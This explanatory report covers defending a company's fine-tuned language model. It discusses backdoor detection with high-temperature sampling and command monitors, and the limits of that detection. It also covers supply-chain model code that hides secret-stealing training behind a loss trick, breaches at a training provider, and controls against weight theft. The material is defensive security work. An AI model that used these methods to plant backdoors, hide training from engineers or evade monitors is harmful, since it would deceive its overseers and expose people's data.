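A backdoor that acts through tools has to issue a command at some point, and Pallakonda and colleagues tested two ways to catch it. The first is to raise the temperature, a setting that makes a model choose improbable tokens more often as it increases. At a very high temperature, their poisoned models issued the upload command on 2% to 4% of ordinary prompts that lacked the trigger. Matching clean models never did so in 12,000 trials. At a rate of 2%, 150 prompts would give a 95% chance of seeing the command at least once (arithmetic). The researchers knew what to look for because they had written the command, but a company would have to notice it among the disordered output that high temperatures produce.

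The second is a monitor that checks each command before it runs. A classifier with 66 million parameters flags commands that look dangerous, and a model with 2 billion parameters then reads the conversation and decides whether the user's request justifies them. On 10,007 commands, the monitor caught every malicious one and stopped 1.73% of the legitimate ones. It added about half a second per command on average. The classifier alone was much faster but stopped 16.35% of legitimate commands.

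Every malicious command in this test was the same upload, so the perfect score shows that the monitor was consistent, but it is little evidence that the monitor would catch other attacks. An upload to an unknown address also looks suspicious in itself. If the insurer's customer version proposed a payment that was £400 too high, the command would look normal, and a monitor would need the claim file to recognise the problem.

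### What theory rules out

*Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that nobody can find a good backdoor without knowing the attacker's aim. Models contain countless harmless triggers, such as "Respond Spanish:" to switch languages, so a search for every conditional behaviour would raise many false alarms. The post also argues that a good backdoor leaves no trace when its trigger is absent.

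The experiments above contradict the second argument, at least for backdoors produced by ordinary training. Those models leaked poisoned training data, responded to partial triggers or revealed the hidden command at high temperatures. But an attacker's model may not leave these traces. Bullwinkel and colleagues concede that extra training could make a backdoor ignore everything except its exact trigger. When Pallakonda and colleagues added reinforcement learning to their smaller model, the leak at the highest temperature fell from 2.96% to 2.06%. This was a modest gain for the attacker, but the added training had not targeted that test.

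In 2022 Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved that a malicious trainer can plant a backdoor triggered by a digital signature. Without the secret key, nobody can feasibly find even one input on which the backdoored and clean models differ. The proof relies on standard cryptographic assumptions and applies to defenders who can only query the model. Their comparable results for defenders who can read the weights cover only models far simpler than a language model. The insurer has its base model's weights, so these results don't make its search for a backdoor hopeless, but no number of passed test prompts can certify that the model is clean.

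Knowing the attacker's aim may not be enough either. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work back from the harmful action to a trigger based on meaning, such as a particular year. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Removing a backdoor

Researchers have also tried to remove backdoors from finished models, usually by assuming something about how the backdoors work. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) proposes removing an unknown backdoor with the help of a dummy one, assuming that the two share internal mechanisms. A hand-made edit like Lazarus might not share mechanisms with the dummy backdoor.

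Pruning deletes the neurons that seem responsible for a backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) shows why choosing them is difficult. The researchers studied models of 1 and 8 billion parameters that switched to French or German after a trigger, and broke the models' activations down into separate features. Some features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly, but features that detect the trigger don't necessarily control the response. Deleting certain other features did suppress the language switch. The researchers could check this because they knew the trigger.

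*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the planted trigger could also set off a backdoor, so blocking one known word does not fix the model.

A company that doesn't know the trigger has no good way to confirm that it has removed a backdoor. If the backdoor no longer activates after treatment, it may be gone, or it may have become more selective, as happened with adversarial training in 2024. Sanderson and colleagues' backdoor also returned after its success rate had fallen to nearly zero. If a base model is free to download, switching to another one is usually cheaper and safer than repairing it.

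### Admitting a base model

The insurer could admit a base model in this order:

1. Download the publisher's original release and check its hashes against the published ones. Avoid copies that a third party has compressed or merged, because *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* lists both steps as places where a backdoor can enter. Check the files for malicious code before loading them, and keep a copy that nobody can change.
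2. If the model is a fine-tuned version of another, obtain that model too and look for large changes confined to a few neurons.
3. Run a trigger scanner before any training of the company's own, and have a person read the candidates. The scanner only runs the model, so this costs much less than training.
4. Test the model with the prompts and tools it will have in service, while changing the date, the company's name and the temperature. Record the commands it issues as well as its replies. A chat window can't show how the model will behave with tools.
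5. For a model that will control tools, add an activation comparison with a public model from a different publisher.
6. Reject the model if a finding has no innocent explanation.
7. After each round of training, repeat the tests and compare the new checkpoint with the admitted base.

A careful publisher could still get a backdoor through all seven steps by using an exact, arbitrary string as the trigger and training the model not to respond to similar strings. Nobody has published detection rates for that case in a 30-billion-parameter model. If the insurer's staff version runs on an isolated network, it still cannot send data out on its own, but the customer version's tools need limits that work even if a backdoor is triggered.

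## How should the training environment be built?

Because training brings sensitive data and outside software together, the company should divide the environment so that one stolen password or malicious file gives an attacker access to only part of it.

### Four zones and one way out

A sensible layout has four zones, each with its own storage and permissions. The first receives raw data, which for the invented insurer is the claim letters. Only the import program and a few named people can read them. A cleaning job removes what training doesn't need, such as account numbers, and passes the rest to the second zone, which holds approved data. Nobody edits files there, so a correction requires a new version with a new hash and a reviewer's name. Training jobs run in the third zone. They can read the approved data and the admitted base model, and they can write checkpoints, but they can't read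 the raw letters or change the approved data. The fourth zone, for releases, holds candidate models, tests and the signing process, and production machines take models only from there.

With these divisions, a malicious training library can read the cleaned letters but not the bank details in the originals, and an engineer who runs training jobs can't quietly rewrite 90 worked examples. The main drawback is delay, because engineers who want to read the original letters when a run goes wrong have to ask for access.

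The training zone should have no outbound network access by default. A run needs nothing from the internet once its files are inside, and the company can keep checked copies of software packages on an internal server. With the block in place, a malicious library can't send the letters out, and a backdoored agent can't upload credentials while engineers test it. Models under test also reached outside systems in 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. Exceptions to the block need care, because if the company opens a path to a public code host for one script, a thief can post data there too.

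Credentials, the keys and passwords that give access to storage and services, should expire within hours so that leaked ones soon stop working. The security firm Wiz examined 50 AI companies and found that 65% had leaked secrets on the code-sharing site GitHub, according to ITPro's *GitHub is awash with leaked AI company secrets*. One leaked token gave access to about 1,000 private models.

Key expiry offers less protection against a thief who acts quickly. Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026) describes two thefts of AI access keys that Wiz traced. In both, someone tested the key 30 minutes after the theft, but heavy use began four days later in one case and seven in the other. A key that lasted eight hours would have prevented nearly all the cost, but a thief could copy a 60 GB checkpoint in much less time.

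People and training runs should have separate accounts. An engineer's account can submit a run but can't open the data or the checkpoints. The run's account can read one dataset and write to one folder, and it expires when the run ends. Someone who steals the engineer's password then has to submit a run to reach the data or checkpoints, which leaves a record and may need a colleague's approval.

The scheduler, which assigns jobs to machines, needs protection too, because whoever controls it can run code on all of them. In November 2025 the security company Oligo described a campaign it called ShadowRay 2.0 against Ray, an open-source program that spreads AI work over many machines. Ray's job interface accepted commands without a password because its developers expected users to keep it on a closed network, but many users had left it open to the internet. The attackers submitted jobs that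 mined cryptocurrency and spread to other clusters.

A model should reach production only through an automated pipeline. After two people agree to the release, the pipeline copies the exact file that the testers approved, identified by its hash. This stops an insider from swapping the file after the tests, but it also makes the pipeline a target for attackers.

Techzine's *CodeBreach enables takeover of AWS GitHub repositories* describes how Wiz researchers took control of the repository for a widely used Amazon programming library. Amazon had set its build system to run only for approved maintainers, but the filter accepted any account number that contained an approved one. The researchers registered an account with such a number and submitted a real bug fix with a hidden extra dependency, which ran during the build and extracted a credential with full administrator rights. A job that only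 tests a proposed change doesn't need such rights, so the insurer's job for testing a candidate model shouldn't hold a key that can publish one.

### Why opening a model file can run a program

Many published models use pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object, and these can include a call to almost any Python function. An attacker can therefore publish a file that loads working weights and also copies passwords from the machine as it loads. Since version 2.6, PyTorch, a widely used training framework, has restricted loading to a list of permitted objects by default. This helps, although attackers could get around the same restriction in earlier versions.

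Safetensors, a format developed by Hugging Face, leaves out the instructions. A safetensors file begins with a header that lists the name, number type, shape and position of each block of weights, and the rest is numbers, so loading it doesn't require running anything from the file. But the weights can still contain a backdoor, and the same download may include other dangerous files, such as a chat template that inserts hidden text into every prompt.

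A downloaded model may also include model code, the Python program that defines how the weights work together. Publishers often supply their own code for new designs, and users let it run by turning on the *trust_remote_code* setting. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors*, found that nearly half of the 60 top text-generation models on Hugging Face require this setting.

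The study, first released in April 2026, showed that such code can steal training data even from a machine with no network connection. The attacker publishes a model with altered code. After a company fine-tunes the model on private data and deploys it, the attacker recovers the data by sending prompts to the model.

During training, the code searches the tokens for patterns typical of secrets, such as an equals sign near the word "key". It assigns each secret an ID and creates an extra training example, in which a fake administrator's command containing that ID is followed by the secret and a check code. It repeats these examples over many steps because a model rarely memorises a random string from a single example. Without the repetition, the success rate fell from 99.75% to zero.

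Engineers might notice the extra training in the loss, the measure of error they watch during a run. The code hides it by reporting this loss:

*L* = *L*(main) + [*L*(extra) − sg(*L*(extra))]

Here sg ("stop gradient") makes the training program treat a value as a constant. The bracket always equals zero, so the extra examples don't change the displayed loss. But the program updates the weights using the loss's gradient, and the sg term adds nothing to that gradient because it is treated as a constant. The first term therefore still trains the model on the secrets.

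Once the model is deployed, the attacker tries the IDs one by one and uses the check codes to separate real secrets from invented ones. Li and colleagues planted artificial secrets in the training data of a 3-billion-parameter model, where they made up about 0.37% of the tokens. In three tasks, the attack recovered 98.4% to 100% of the secrets exactly, while ordinary performance fell by at most 2.9%. Recovery rates were similar for three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In a separate test on real company emails, the search rules found 98.9% of the sensitive strings.

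Four code scanners raised no alerts. Gemini 3 Pro audited the code 20 times and GPT-5.6 Sol 10 times, and neither recognised the theft. Training took 13.8% longer, but a company would probably miss the slowdown without a clean run for comparison.

The attack might recover a smaller share of the insurer's secrets. When secrets made up 0.68% of the tokens, the success rate fell to 66.9% on the 3-billion-parameter model and 84.8% on an 8-billion-parameter one. In a 400-token claim letter with 20 tokens of account and phone numbers, secrets would make up 5%. But the attacker writes the search rules and could look only for one bank's account numbers.

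Blocking outbound traffic doesn't stop this attack, because the secrets leave inside the approved model. The best defence is to refuse to run the publisher's code and load the model with an implementation from a mainstream library, or have an engineer write one. Removing account numbers and passwords before training also leaves much less to steal.

The other defences that Li and colleagues tested are weaker or have greater drawbacks. A filter on the model's output stopped 77% of plain secrets but only 6% of encoded ones. Differential privacy reduced the attack's success rate to zero, but it also removed over half of the improvement from fine-tuning on tasks where the model had to learn a new ability. Malicious code could also switch it off.

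### What a signature proves

To sign a model, the publisher runs a tool that hashes every file in the model's folder and lists the hashes in a manifest. The publisher then signs the manifest with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check who signed it. Sigstore, a free signing service, avoids long-lived keys. The publisher logs in, receives a certificate, valid for about ten minutes, that ties a temporary key to that login, signs the manifest, and discards the key.

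The tool also records the signature in a transparency log, a public list that nobody can alter without detection. If a thief signs a model in the publisher's name, the publisher can find the entry there. The user's machine recomputes the hashes, checks that the signature belongs to the expected publisher, confirms the log entry, and loads the model only if everything matches. It should repeat these checks at every load, because an intruder may change the files after the download.

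Signatures also reduce the need to trust the site that hosts a model. After an intrusion into its systems in July 2026, Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with its public models (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). Users of signed models could have checked for tampering themselves.

A company needs build provenance to know how a publisher made a file, because a signature doesn't show this. The main standard is SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts). At level 1, the build process records how it produced the file. At level 2, a hosted build service creates and signs the record. At level 3, the service also isolates builds from one another and keeps its signing key away from the code it is building. For a training run, the record would list hashes of the base model, the dataset, the training code and the settings. Level 3 matters most against an insider, since an engineer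 who controls the training code still can't forge the record. But training rarely produces identical weights twice, so an auditor usually can't check the record by repeating the run and comparing the weights.

A bill of materials lists what went into a model: software packages and their versions, datasets and their sources, the base model, and any later additions to the weights. The two main formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, have fields for models and data. If the insurer discovered that a supplier of worked examples was dishonest, it could look up every checkpoint trained on that supplier's work. The list may have gaps, though, because many publishers of open-weight models don't disclose their training data.

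These records all prove where a model came from, but a harmful model can have a complete and valid set of them. A publisher who plants a backdoor can sign the result correctly. If an intruder had used the administrator rights from the Amazon case to add malicious code, the build service could have issued accurate provenance for it. The insurer needs signatures to confirm that it is running the model it tested, but it can learn how the model behaves only from the tests.

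### The Fireworks AI breaches

Many companies pay a supplier to handle the training environment. Fireworks AI, a Californian company with over 10,000 customers, runs open-weight models and fine-tunes them on data that customers upload. Its co-founder Lin Qiao says in Observer's *Lin Qiao’s Fireworks AI Bets on Specialized Models Over General A.I. Hype* (2026) that some customers retrain every few hours. Intruders got into Fireworks AI's systems twice in October 2026.

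Fireworks discovered the first breach on 6 October. The intruders had used an employee's credentials, according to Cybernews' *Uber confirms data breach exposing thousands of drivers’ personal information*, but how they got them is unconfirmed. Fireworks at first reported that the intruders had read environment variables, settings that often hold keys, from some customers' evaluation jobs. It had found no evidence that they reached models or datasets, according to TechRadar's *Uber data breach sees hackers steal license information on thousands of drivers*.

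A month later, Fireworks revised this to say that the intruders had also taken billing information and, from a limited set of accounts, "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" (Claims Journal, *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks*, 2026). "Incomplete models" could mean checkpoints from unfinished runs or partial copies of finished models.

The second breach began on 23 October at an outside cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines. The intruders used the provider to reach Fireworks' development machines the next day and ran a program that exposed more customer data, according to *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026). An unnamed source quoted by Claims Journal put the number of files at tens of thousands. Fireworks attributes the first breach to a financially motivated criminal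 group but hasn't publicly said who it thinks carried out the second.

Intruders stole Uber's images of drivers' licences and the text extracted from them. Uber has notified 149,346 people, according to UA.News' *Uber reports data breach affecting nearly 150,000 drivers*. Uber's investigation dated the theft to 7 October, the day after Fireworks noticed the intrusion. ITPro's *Thousands of driver's licenses exposed in Uber data breach* explains that the files were in cloud storage Uber had set up for Fireworks' work, and that its alerts didn't go off because the intruders used valid credentials.

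Accounts differ on who should have protected that storage. Uber said in a regulatory filing that its own cloud security team oversaw it. A former driver who sued Fireworks on 17 November alleges that Fireworks was responsible for controlling access, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fireworks AI Sued Over Uber Driver Data Breach* (2026).

On 2 November, the workplace software company Notion learned of a breach at Fireworks AI, which was first thought to affect only synthetic test data. Four days later, Fireworks warned that real records might be involved. By 8 November, Notion knew that the intruders had taken users' conversations with its AI, affecting less than 1% of workspaces, according to UA.News' *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to Fireworks AI Hack*. The conversations did not include users' names but did include whatever they had typed, possibly passwords.

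The attack on Cursor, which makes a code editor, went furthest. Cursor had sensibly limited the key it gave Fireworks to a read-only storage area containing records of coding sessions. But Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension* reports that some of the records contained working credentials, which the attacker used to enter Cursor's internal tools and find more. On 29 October, the attacker placed a tampered copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, in Cursor's extension marketplace, where it stayed for about 11 hours. It tried to install a backdoor for remote login and reached at most 5,000 users. It is unclear which of the two breaches exposed the original key.

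Choosing a different supplier might not have helped. Infobae reports that Wiz counted at least 14 AI platforms with security incidents between October and early November. Wiz found no flaw common to the incidents and too little evidence to blame one group for all of them.

### Choosing where to train

A company can train on its own hardware, on cloud machines it rents and configures, or through a managed service like Fireworks. The choice determines who can reach the data and checkpoints.

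| Where training runs | Who can reach the data and checkpoints | Who sets up the zones |
|---|---|---|
| Own hardware | The company's administrators, anyone with physical access, and intruders in its network | The company |
| Cloud tenancy | The company's administrators, some of the cloud provider's staff and systems, and anyone who steals an administrator's login | The company, using the provider's tools |
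| Managed service | The company's account holders, the service's staff and systems, its subcontractors, and anyone who steals their credentials | Mostly the service |

Company-owned hardware involves the fewest outsiders, but it is only safer if the company runs it well. The owners of the Ray clusters controlled their own settings and still left the clusters open to attack. For an insurer that already has a competent cloud team, a separate cloud tenancy is probably the best choice, because the team can build all four zones there without buying machines. Confidential computing can reduce what the cloud provider's staff can see.

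A managed service makes sense for a company that lacks such a team, but the company should send it as little as possible. It should remove secrets and account numbers before uploading data, and delete datasets and checkpoints from the service after each run. Notion deleted its files only after the warning. Any key the company gives the service should open only one dataset and expire quickly. Fireworks warned its customers that deleting the stored copy of a leaked key doesn't disable it, so the company has to revoke the key with its issuer.

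The contract should require prompt notice of a breach, though early notice may be incomplete. Notion, for example, needed six days after the first warning to learn what the intruders had taken. The company should also treat the finished model like any other download and test it for backdoors before release, because a thief with access to the service might also be able to change the weights.

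## How can the model's weights be kept from theft?

Over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, a thief could copy the invented insurer's 60 GB model in eight minutes (arithmetic). Copying leaves the original in place, so the insurer might never notice the theft. Most defences either reduce the number of people and programs that can reach the weights or slow down anyone who tries to copy them.

The standard reference is *Securing AI Model Weights*, which RAND (2024) wrote for developers of the most advanced models. It draws on interviews with experts from AI companies, the security industry and government.

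### RAND's attackers and security levels

RAND lists 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting closer to the weights, in nine categories. Some are everyday methods, such as guessing passwords or exploiting outdated software. Others are rare, such as training a spy to apply for a job at the company or seizing the building by force. Attackers have used the vast majority of them in the real world. The categories are often separate routes to the weights, so strong defenses in one don't make up for a gap in another. For example, a company with excellent protection against malicious code can still lose its model through a forgotten backup.

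The study sorts attackers into five classes by the resources and skill behind an operation. Experts then estimated how likely one operation from each class was to succeed with each attack method against an average technology company with basic security. According to RAND's announcement of the study (2024), an amateur might have less than a 20% chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in a model's machine-learning software, while the best-resourced state would have more than an 80% chance. These figures are rough averages of opinion, and the experts agreed much more about amateurs and criminals than about states.

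Each of the five security levels (SL1 to SL5) should stop one class of attacker and all the weaker ones.

| Level | Strongest attacker it should stop | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Encrypted weights, access by role, multifactor login, a log of who opened the weights |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, hardware login keys, searches for stray copies, penetration tests by outsiders |
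| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | A few central copies on dedicated machines, no direct reading of the weights, approval by two people, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on output, confidential computing, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, formal verification of key hardware, eight independent layers |

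A layer counts as independent if it would hold even after all the others had failed.

Most companies can't reach level 4, as much because of the staff it requires as the equipment. RAND expects a security team of about 100 with the power to overrule product managers, including at least ten people with hands-on experience of state hackers. Ordinary cloud services probably can't meet the storage rules, which require at least a separate room for the company's hardware. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach level 5, and that doing so would probably take help from national security agencies.

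*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for level 5, assumes an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. It puts the weights in enclaves on a network with no outside connection, in buildings that meet the construction rules for handling US intelligence secrets. Shielding stops radio emissions from leaking information, and nobody enters alone. The draft begins with the measures that take years to prepare, because its goal is to make level 5 possible by 2028 or 2029.

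### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that security assessments had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below level 3. The Greek news site Protothema attributes the ratings to two unnamed people familiar with the matter. Reuters could not verify the report independently, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*.

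Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper on the record that neither is fully at level 3. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) adds that Anthropic had conceded much of this in its August risk report. The company wrote that its defences were insufficient against sophisticated insiders and advanced state hackers, and maintained that no leading developer had reached the necessary level.

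In response to the December report, Anthropic said that protecting the most powerful models is a national security matter that requires government and industry to cooperate. It also said it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and moved dozens of employees to security work, according to the Israeli outlet ynet's *חשש בארה"ב*. Protothema reports that OpenAI told the newspaper that model security was among its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools.

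The ratings are plausible, although RAND's levels are a rough guide and nobody issues certificates for them. Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads the group behind the level 5 standard, gave a similar estimate well before, in a May 2025 talk titled *Security* (Thiergart, 2025). She put most leading labs between the end of level 2 and a solid level 3. If both estimates are right, even companies with billions to spend have found level 3 slow to achieve.

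### Which level suits an ordinary company?

RAND wrote its levels for models whose theft could endanger the public, and it sees no value in guarding copies of a model that anyone can download. The insurer's model falls between these cases, because its base is public but its weights may contain passages from claimants' letters. A foreign intelligence service has little reason to mount a major operation to steal the weights, but a criminal who wants to extort the insurer has a reason to take them, and an employee leaving for a competitor might too.

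Level 2 is a sensible minimum for such a company. It mostly means applying ordinary good practice everywhere. Small and medium-sized organisations are usually better off buying established security products than writing their own. But level 2 doesn't cover insiders, which RAND calls one of the biggest remaining risks at that level.

Full level 3 would be hard to justify. It calls for a security team of at least two dozen people or 5% of the workforce, whichever is larger. With 5,000 employees, the insurer would need 250 security staff. Level 3 also forbids any third-party service from accessing the weights, which rules out training through a managed service such as Fireworks.

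The insurer should instead complete level 2 and add the level 3 measures that protect best against insiders: fewer copies, approval by two people and a narrow interface to the weights. This is a compromise, because RAND generally advises companies to finish one level before they invest in the next. Still, much of this plan is among the priorities that RAND set for frontier labs in 2024. RAND considered those priorities feasible within a year, though few organisations had adopted them. A company whose model holds valuable trade secrets, such as unpublished drug research, has more reason to pay for all of level 3.

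### Fewer copies, and none on laptops

Ordinary work produces many copies of a model's weights. One engineer copies them to a test server, another to a faster disk, and the backup system copies both. Each copy may have different permissions, so a thief can target the least protected one.

At level 2, the weights stay on servers that control access and encrypt what they store, and the company either blocks unauthorised copies or regularly searches its network for them. At level 3, employees can't make a new copy themselves, and the company keeps only a few copies in central locations, such as one for training and one for production.

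Model weights should be banned from laptops entirely. Thiergart said in 2025 that researchers at some AI labs still had weights on theirs, and a 60 GB file fits easily on an ordinary laptop. People travel with laptops, lose them and connect them to home networks. Even a computer that holds nothing secret can let an intruder in. RAND describes how the breach of LastPass, a password manager, began with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer, for which a fix had been available for more than two years.

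The insurer could manage with a production copy, a test copy and an encrypted backup. It might also want to keep a few old checkpoints to help it work out when a backdoor entered the model. It could encrypt these checkpoints, store them offline and have a different team hold the key. It should delete the rest of the twenty copies.

Encryption protects the weights on a stolen disk or backup only if the thief doesn't also get the key, so the key belongs in a separate key management system. Encryption does much less against an intruder who controls a program allowed to decrypt the weights.

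A decoy can help reveal such an intruder. The insurer could put a fake model file that nobody has a reason to open on a server and set an alert for any access to it. This costs little, though RAND notes that many experts consider decoys ineffective.

### Approval by two people

At level 3, at least two people must approve any change to sensitive code. Several people, including a senior executive such as the head of information security, must approve any additional full copy of the weights. They approve a fixed number of copies in advance, and the system records each one.

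The rule stops a single dishonest engineer or an outsider who has stolen one engineer's password, but it fails if someone can bypass it. Many code systems have an emergency option that skips review, and an administrator may be able to open the files directly instead of using the approved tool. The insurer should test these routes itself.

An attacker who has taken over two employees' computers can propose a change from one and approve it from the other at night. At level 4, RAND counters this with a delay of at least 24 hours, so that others can see the change and block it. An insurer can adopt the delay without the rest of level 4, because few changes to this code are urgent. In a small team, the greater danger is probably a colleague who approves every change without reading it.

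### A narrow interface to the weights

Most people who work with a model only need to send it text, measure its answers or train it further, and a program can do this for them without giving them the weights file. Under RAND's security level 3, therefore, even authorised users can read the weights directly only on isolated machines.

For staff who only use the model, the interface accepts text and returns the answer. Engineers who fine-tune it need additional functions. For example, one can accept inputs and return the results of the model's last layer, while another accepts the error signal for that layer and returns the corresponding signal for the inputs. Security staff have to review such functions closely. If a function returns one weight per call, an engineer can copy a model with 30 billion weights by calling it 30 billion times. A function that evaluates the model with any formula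 the engineer supplies can also leak all the weights.

Research often needs more freedom than that. RAND's second option lets engineers run any code they like on a protected server but limits how much output they can take away. For models of 1 TB or more, RAND suggests a limit of 1 GB a month for each researcher and no more than 50 accounts. These limits would be far too generous for the insurer. Compressed to 4 bits per weight, which still gives decent performance, its model takes up 15 GB. Fifty accounts, with a combined allowance of 50 GB a month, could remove it in nine days. An allowance in proportion to the model's size would be about 60 MB a month for each engineer. Five engineers using all of it would need 50 months to remove the compressed model.

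The third option is a room with isolated computers, where engineers can do anything with the weights but can't carry storage devices in or out. It suits work that needs the most flexibility, but it costs more and is harder to scale.

Many popular tools for debugging and studying models load the full weights, so the insurer's engineers would have to adapt them to the narrow interface or use them under the second or third option. The interface also does not prevent an outsider from collecting the model's answers and training a copy on them, which is a different kind of theft.

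### A cap on outbound traffic

*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB over the network, whatever method they used. A cap on outgoing data therefore limits theft even if the company never identifies the attack, but it has to cover every exit, including backups, logs and administrators' connections.

A limit on outgoing data gives more protection the larger the model is compared with the traffic that has to leave. At 500 MB of answers a day, the invented insurer's 60 GB of weights equal 120 days of answers. Compressed to 4 bits per weight, they equal only 30 days.

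The cap needs some slack for busy days. Suppose the insurer sets it at 1 GB a day, twice the average. A thief inside the model server could then send out 500 MB of weights a day without delaying any answers, and would have the whole compressed model in 30 days. Total traffic would double, which the insurer should notice if anyone looks at the daily figure. A thief who added only 10% to the traffic would be harder to spot but would need 300 days.

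Even 30 days may be too high an estimate. RAND advises companies to assume that the useful size of a model is at most a tenth of its size in memory, because people will keep finding better ways to compress it. For the insurer, that means 6 GB, or 12 days of answers. A thief who knows which public base model the insurer used also needs only the differences between it and the insurer's version, and these may compress further. Some companies fine-tune by training a small file of additional weights, called an adapter, and leave the base unchanged. A 250 MB adapter would equal half a day's answers.

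At level 4, RAND suggests limiting a year's output to a small share of the weights' size, such as 5%. That would allow the insurer 3 GB a year, but it produces about 180 GB of answers. With the same traffic, a company would need a model of more than 3.6 TB to meet the limit (arithmetic). Thiergart and colleagues state the same assumption explicitly, that the weights must be much larger than the outputs, and say that a company for which this isn't true needs other controls. This applies to the insurer. Its cap can lengthen a theft from minutes to days or weeks, which gives its monitoring time to work, but can't prevent the theft.

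The insurer can slow the theft by reducing legitimate traffic. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* points out that text compresses very well and that weights generally don't. If the insurer compressed its answers to a quarter of their size before they left the protected server, it could cut the cap from 1 GB to 250 MB. The same thief could then take only 125 MB a day and would need 120 days to copy the 4-bit model.

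The position of the cap matters too. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) recommends physically separating the servers that hold the weights from those that add images and other material to the response. The insurer's application can attach scanned letters and PDF files on a second machine, so only the model's text has to cross the capped link.

RAND's level 4 enforces the limit in hardware, such as a cable that can't carry more, because an intruder may be able to change a software setting. A company that rents cloud machines can't choose the cables, but it can put the limit on a separate gateway whose administrators have no access to the model server. It should also count and limit each user's traffic. An employee who gets 50 answers a day receives about 100 kB. Even if the insurer allowed ten times that, someone using one stolen account would need about 41 years to copy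 out 15 GB. This per-user limit doesn't stop an intruder who controls the server.

RAND's experts argued heatedly about caps. Some thought them extremely useful and not very disruptive, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. They may have disagreed partly because the size of the model relative to traffic differs greatly from company to company. Blocking all unapproved destinations is less controversial. OpenAI had adopted such a rule to protect its weights, according to Babel's Ukrainian summary of a 2025 *Financial Times* report.

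### Confidential computing

Encryption normally protects weights in storage and on the network, but a machine has to decrypt them before it can run the model. Whoever controls the machine can then copy them from memory. If a company rents cloud servers, those people include some of the provider's administrators and anyone who has broken into the provider's systems. Confidential computing is meant to stop them from copying the weights.

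First, the processor sets aside a region of memory for the insurer's program and encrypts everything it writes there with a key that never leaves the chip. The cloud provider's operating system can start and stop the program, but it can read that memory only in encrypted form. The GPU, the chip that does most of the model's calculations, has a similar mode that blocks the rest of the machine from reading its memory.

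The insurer then uses attestation to verify that it is dealing with such a machine. The processor computes a hash of the code it has loaded and signs the hash with a secret key that traces back to the manufacturer. The GPU supplies its own signed report. A server the insurer controls checks the signatures against the manufacturers' certificates and compares the hashes with a list of approved versions. It also sends a fresh random number, which the signed report must include, so that nobody can replay an old report from a genuine machine.

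If everything matches, the insurer's server releases the key to the weights, encrypted so that only the program in the protected memory can decrypt it. That program fetches the encrypted model file, decrypts it inside the protected memory and sends the weights to the GPU over an encrypted connection. The GPU decrypts them internally and runs the model. If the provider has changed the program in any way, the hash doesn't match and the server doesn't release the key.

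Attestation proves which code is running, but not that the code is safe. If the approved inference program has a flaw that lets a user read its memory, the weights can leak even though the hardware is working as intended. RAND therefore wants the protected program to be audited and signed, and to output only the model's response. Anyone who can add a hash to the approved list can authorise a program that exports the weights, so changes to the list also need approval from two people.

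The extra encryption adds delay mainly when data moves between the processor and the GPU. The delay depends on the model, the chips and whether several GPUs share the work, so the insurer should measure it on its own model before committing.

The protection has gaps at the hardware level. Thiergart and colleagues note that on Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, memory isolation and code verification depend on the main processor's protected environment. An attacker who defeats the processor's protection can therefore undermine the GPU's. Commercial products also exclude physical attacks from the threats they promise to resist.

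That exclusion matters because a chip has to hold data unencrypted while it computes, so anyone who can open the server could target it. RAND wants the protected environment to resist physical attacks, but noted in 2024 that the versions in GPUs did not. An attacker who extracted the secret key that signs attestation reports could use it to certify an unprotected machine as secure. Side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signs such as timing or power use, don't always require physical access. RAND's experts disagreed widely about how feasible these attacks are, and RAND calls for advanced countermeasures only at level 5.

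Confidential computing is still worth having if the insurer runs the model in a large cloud. An attacker there is more likely to steal an administrator's login than to open a server in a guarded building, and the technique also makes it harder for the host to tamper with the weights in memory. It adds less protection on the insurer's own hardware, where the same few people may control both the machines and the list of approved programs.

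### Know-how that no vault can hold

A thief might want a company's training method more than the model itself. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) extends RAND's framework to this kind of knowledge, identifying 44 attack vectors and proposing five security levels of its own. Know-how is harder to lock away than a file of weights because it is spread across code, documents, chat messages and people's memories. Someone can pass on an important part of it in a short conversation or read it off a colleague's screen.

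A traffic cap can't protect the insurer's recipe for cleaning letters and choosing worked examples, because a document describing it might take up only 20 kB, the size of ten answers.

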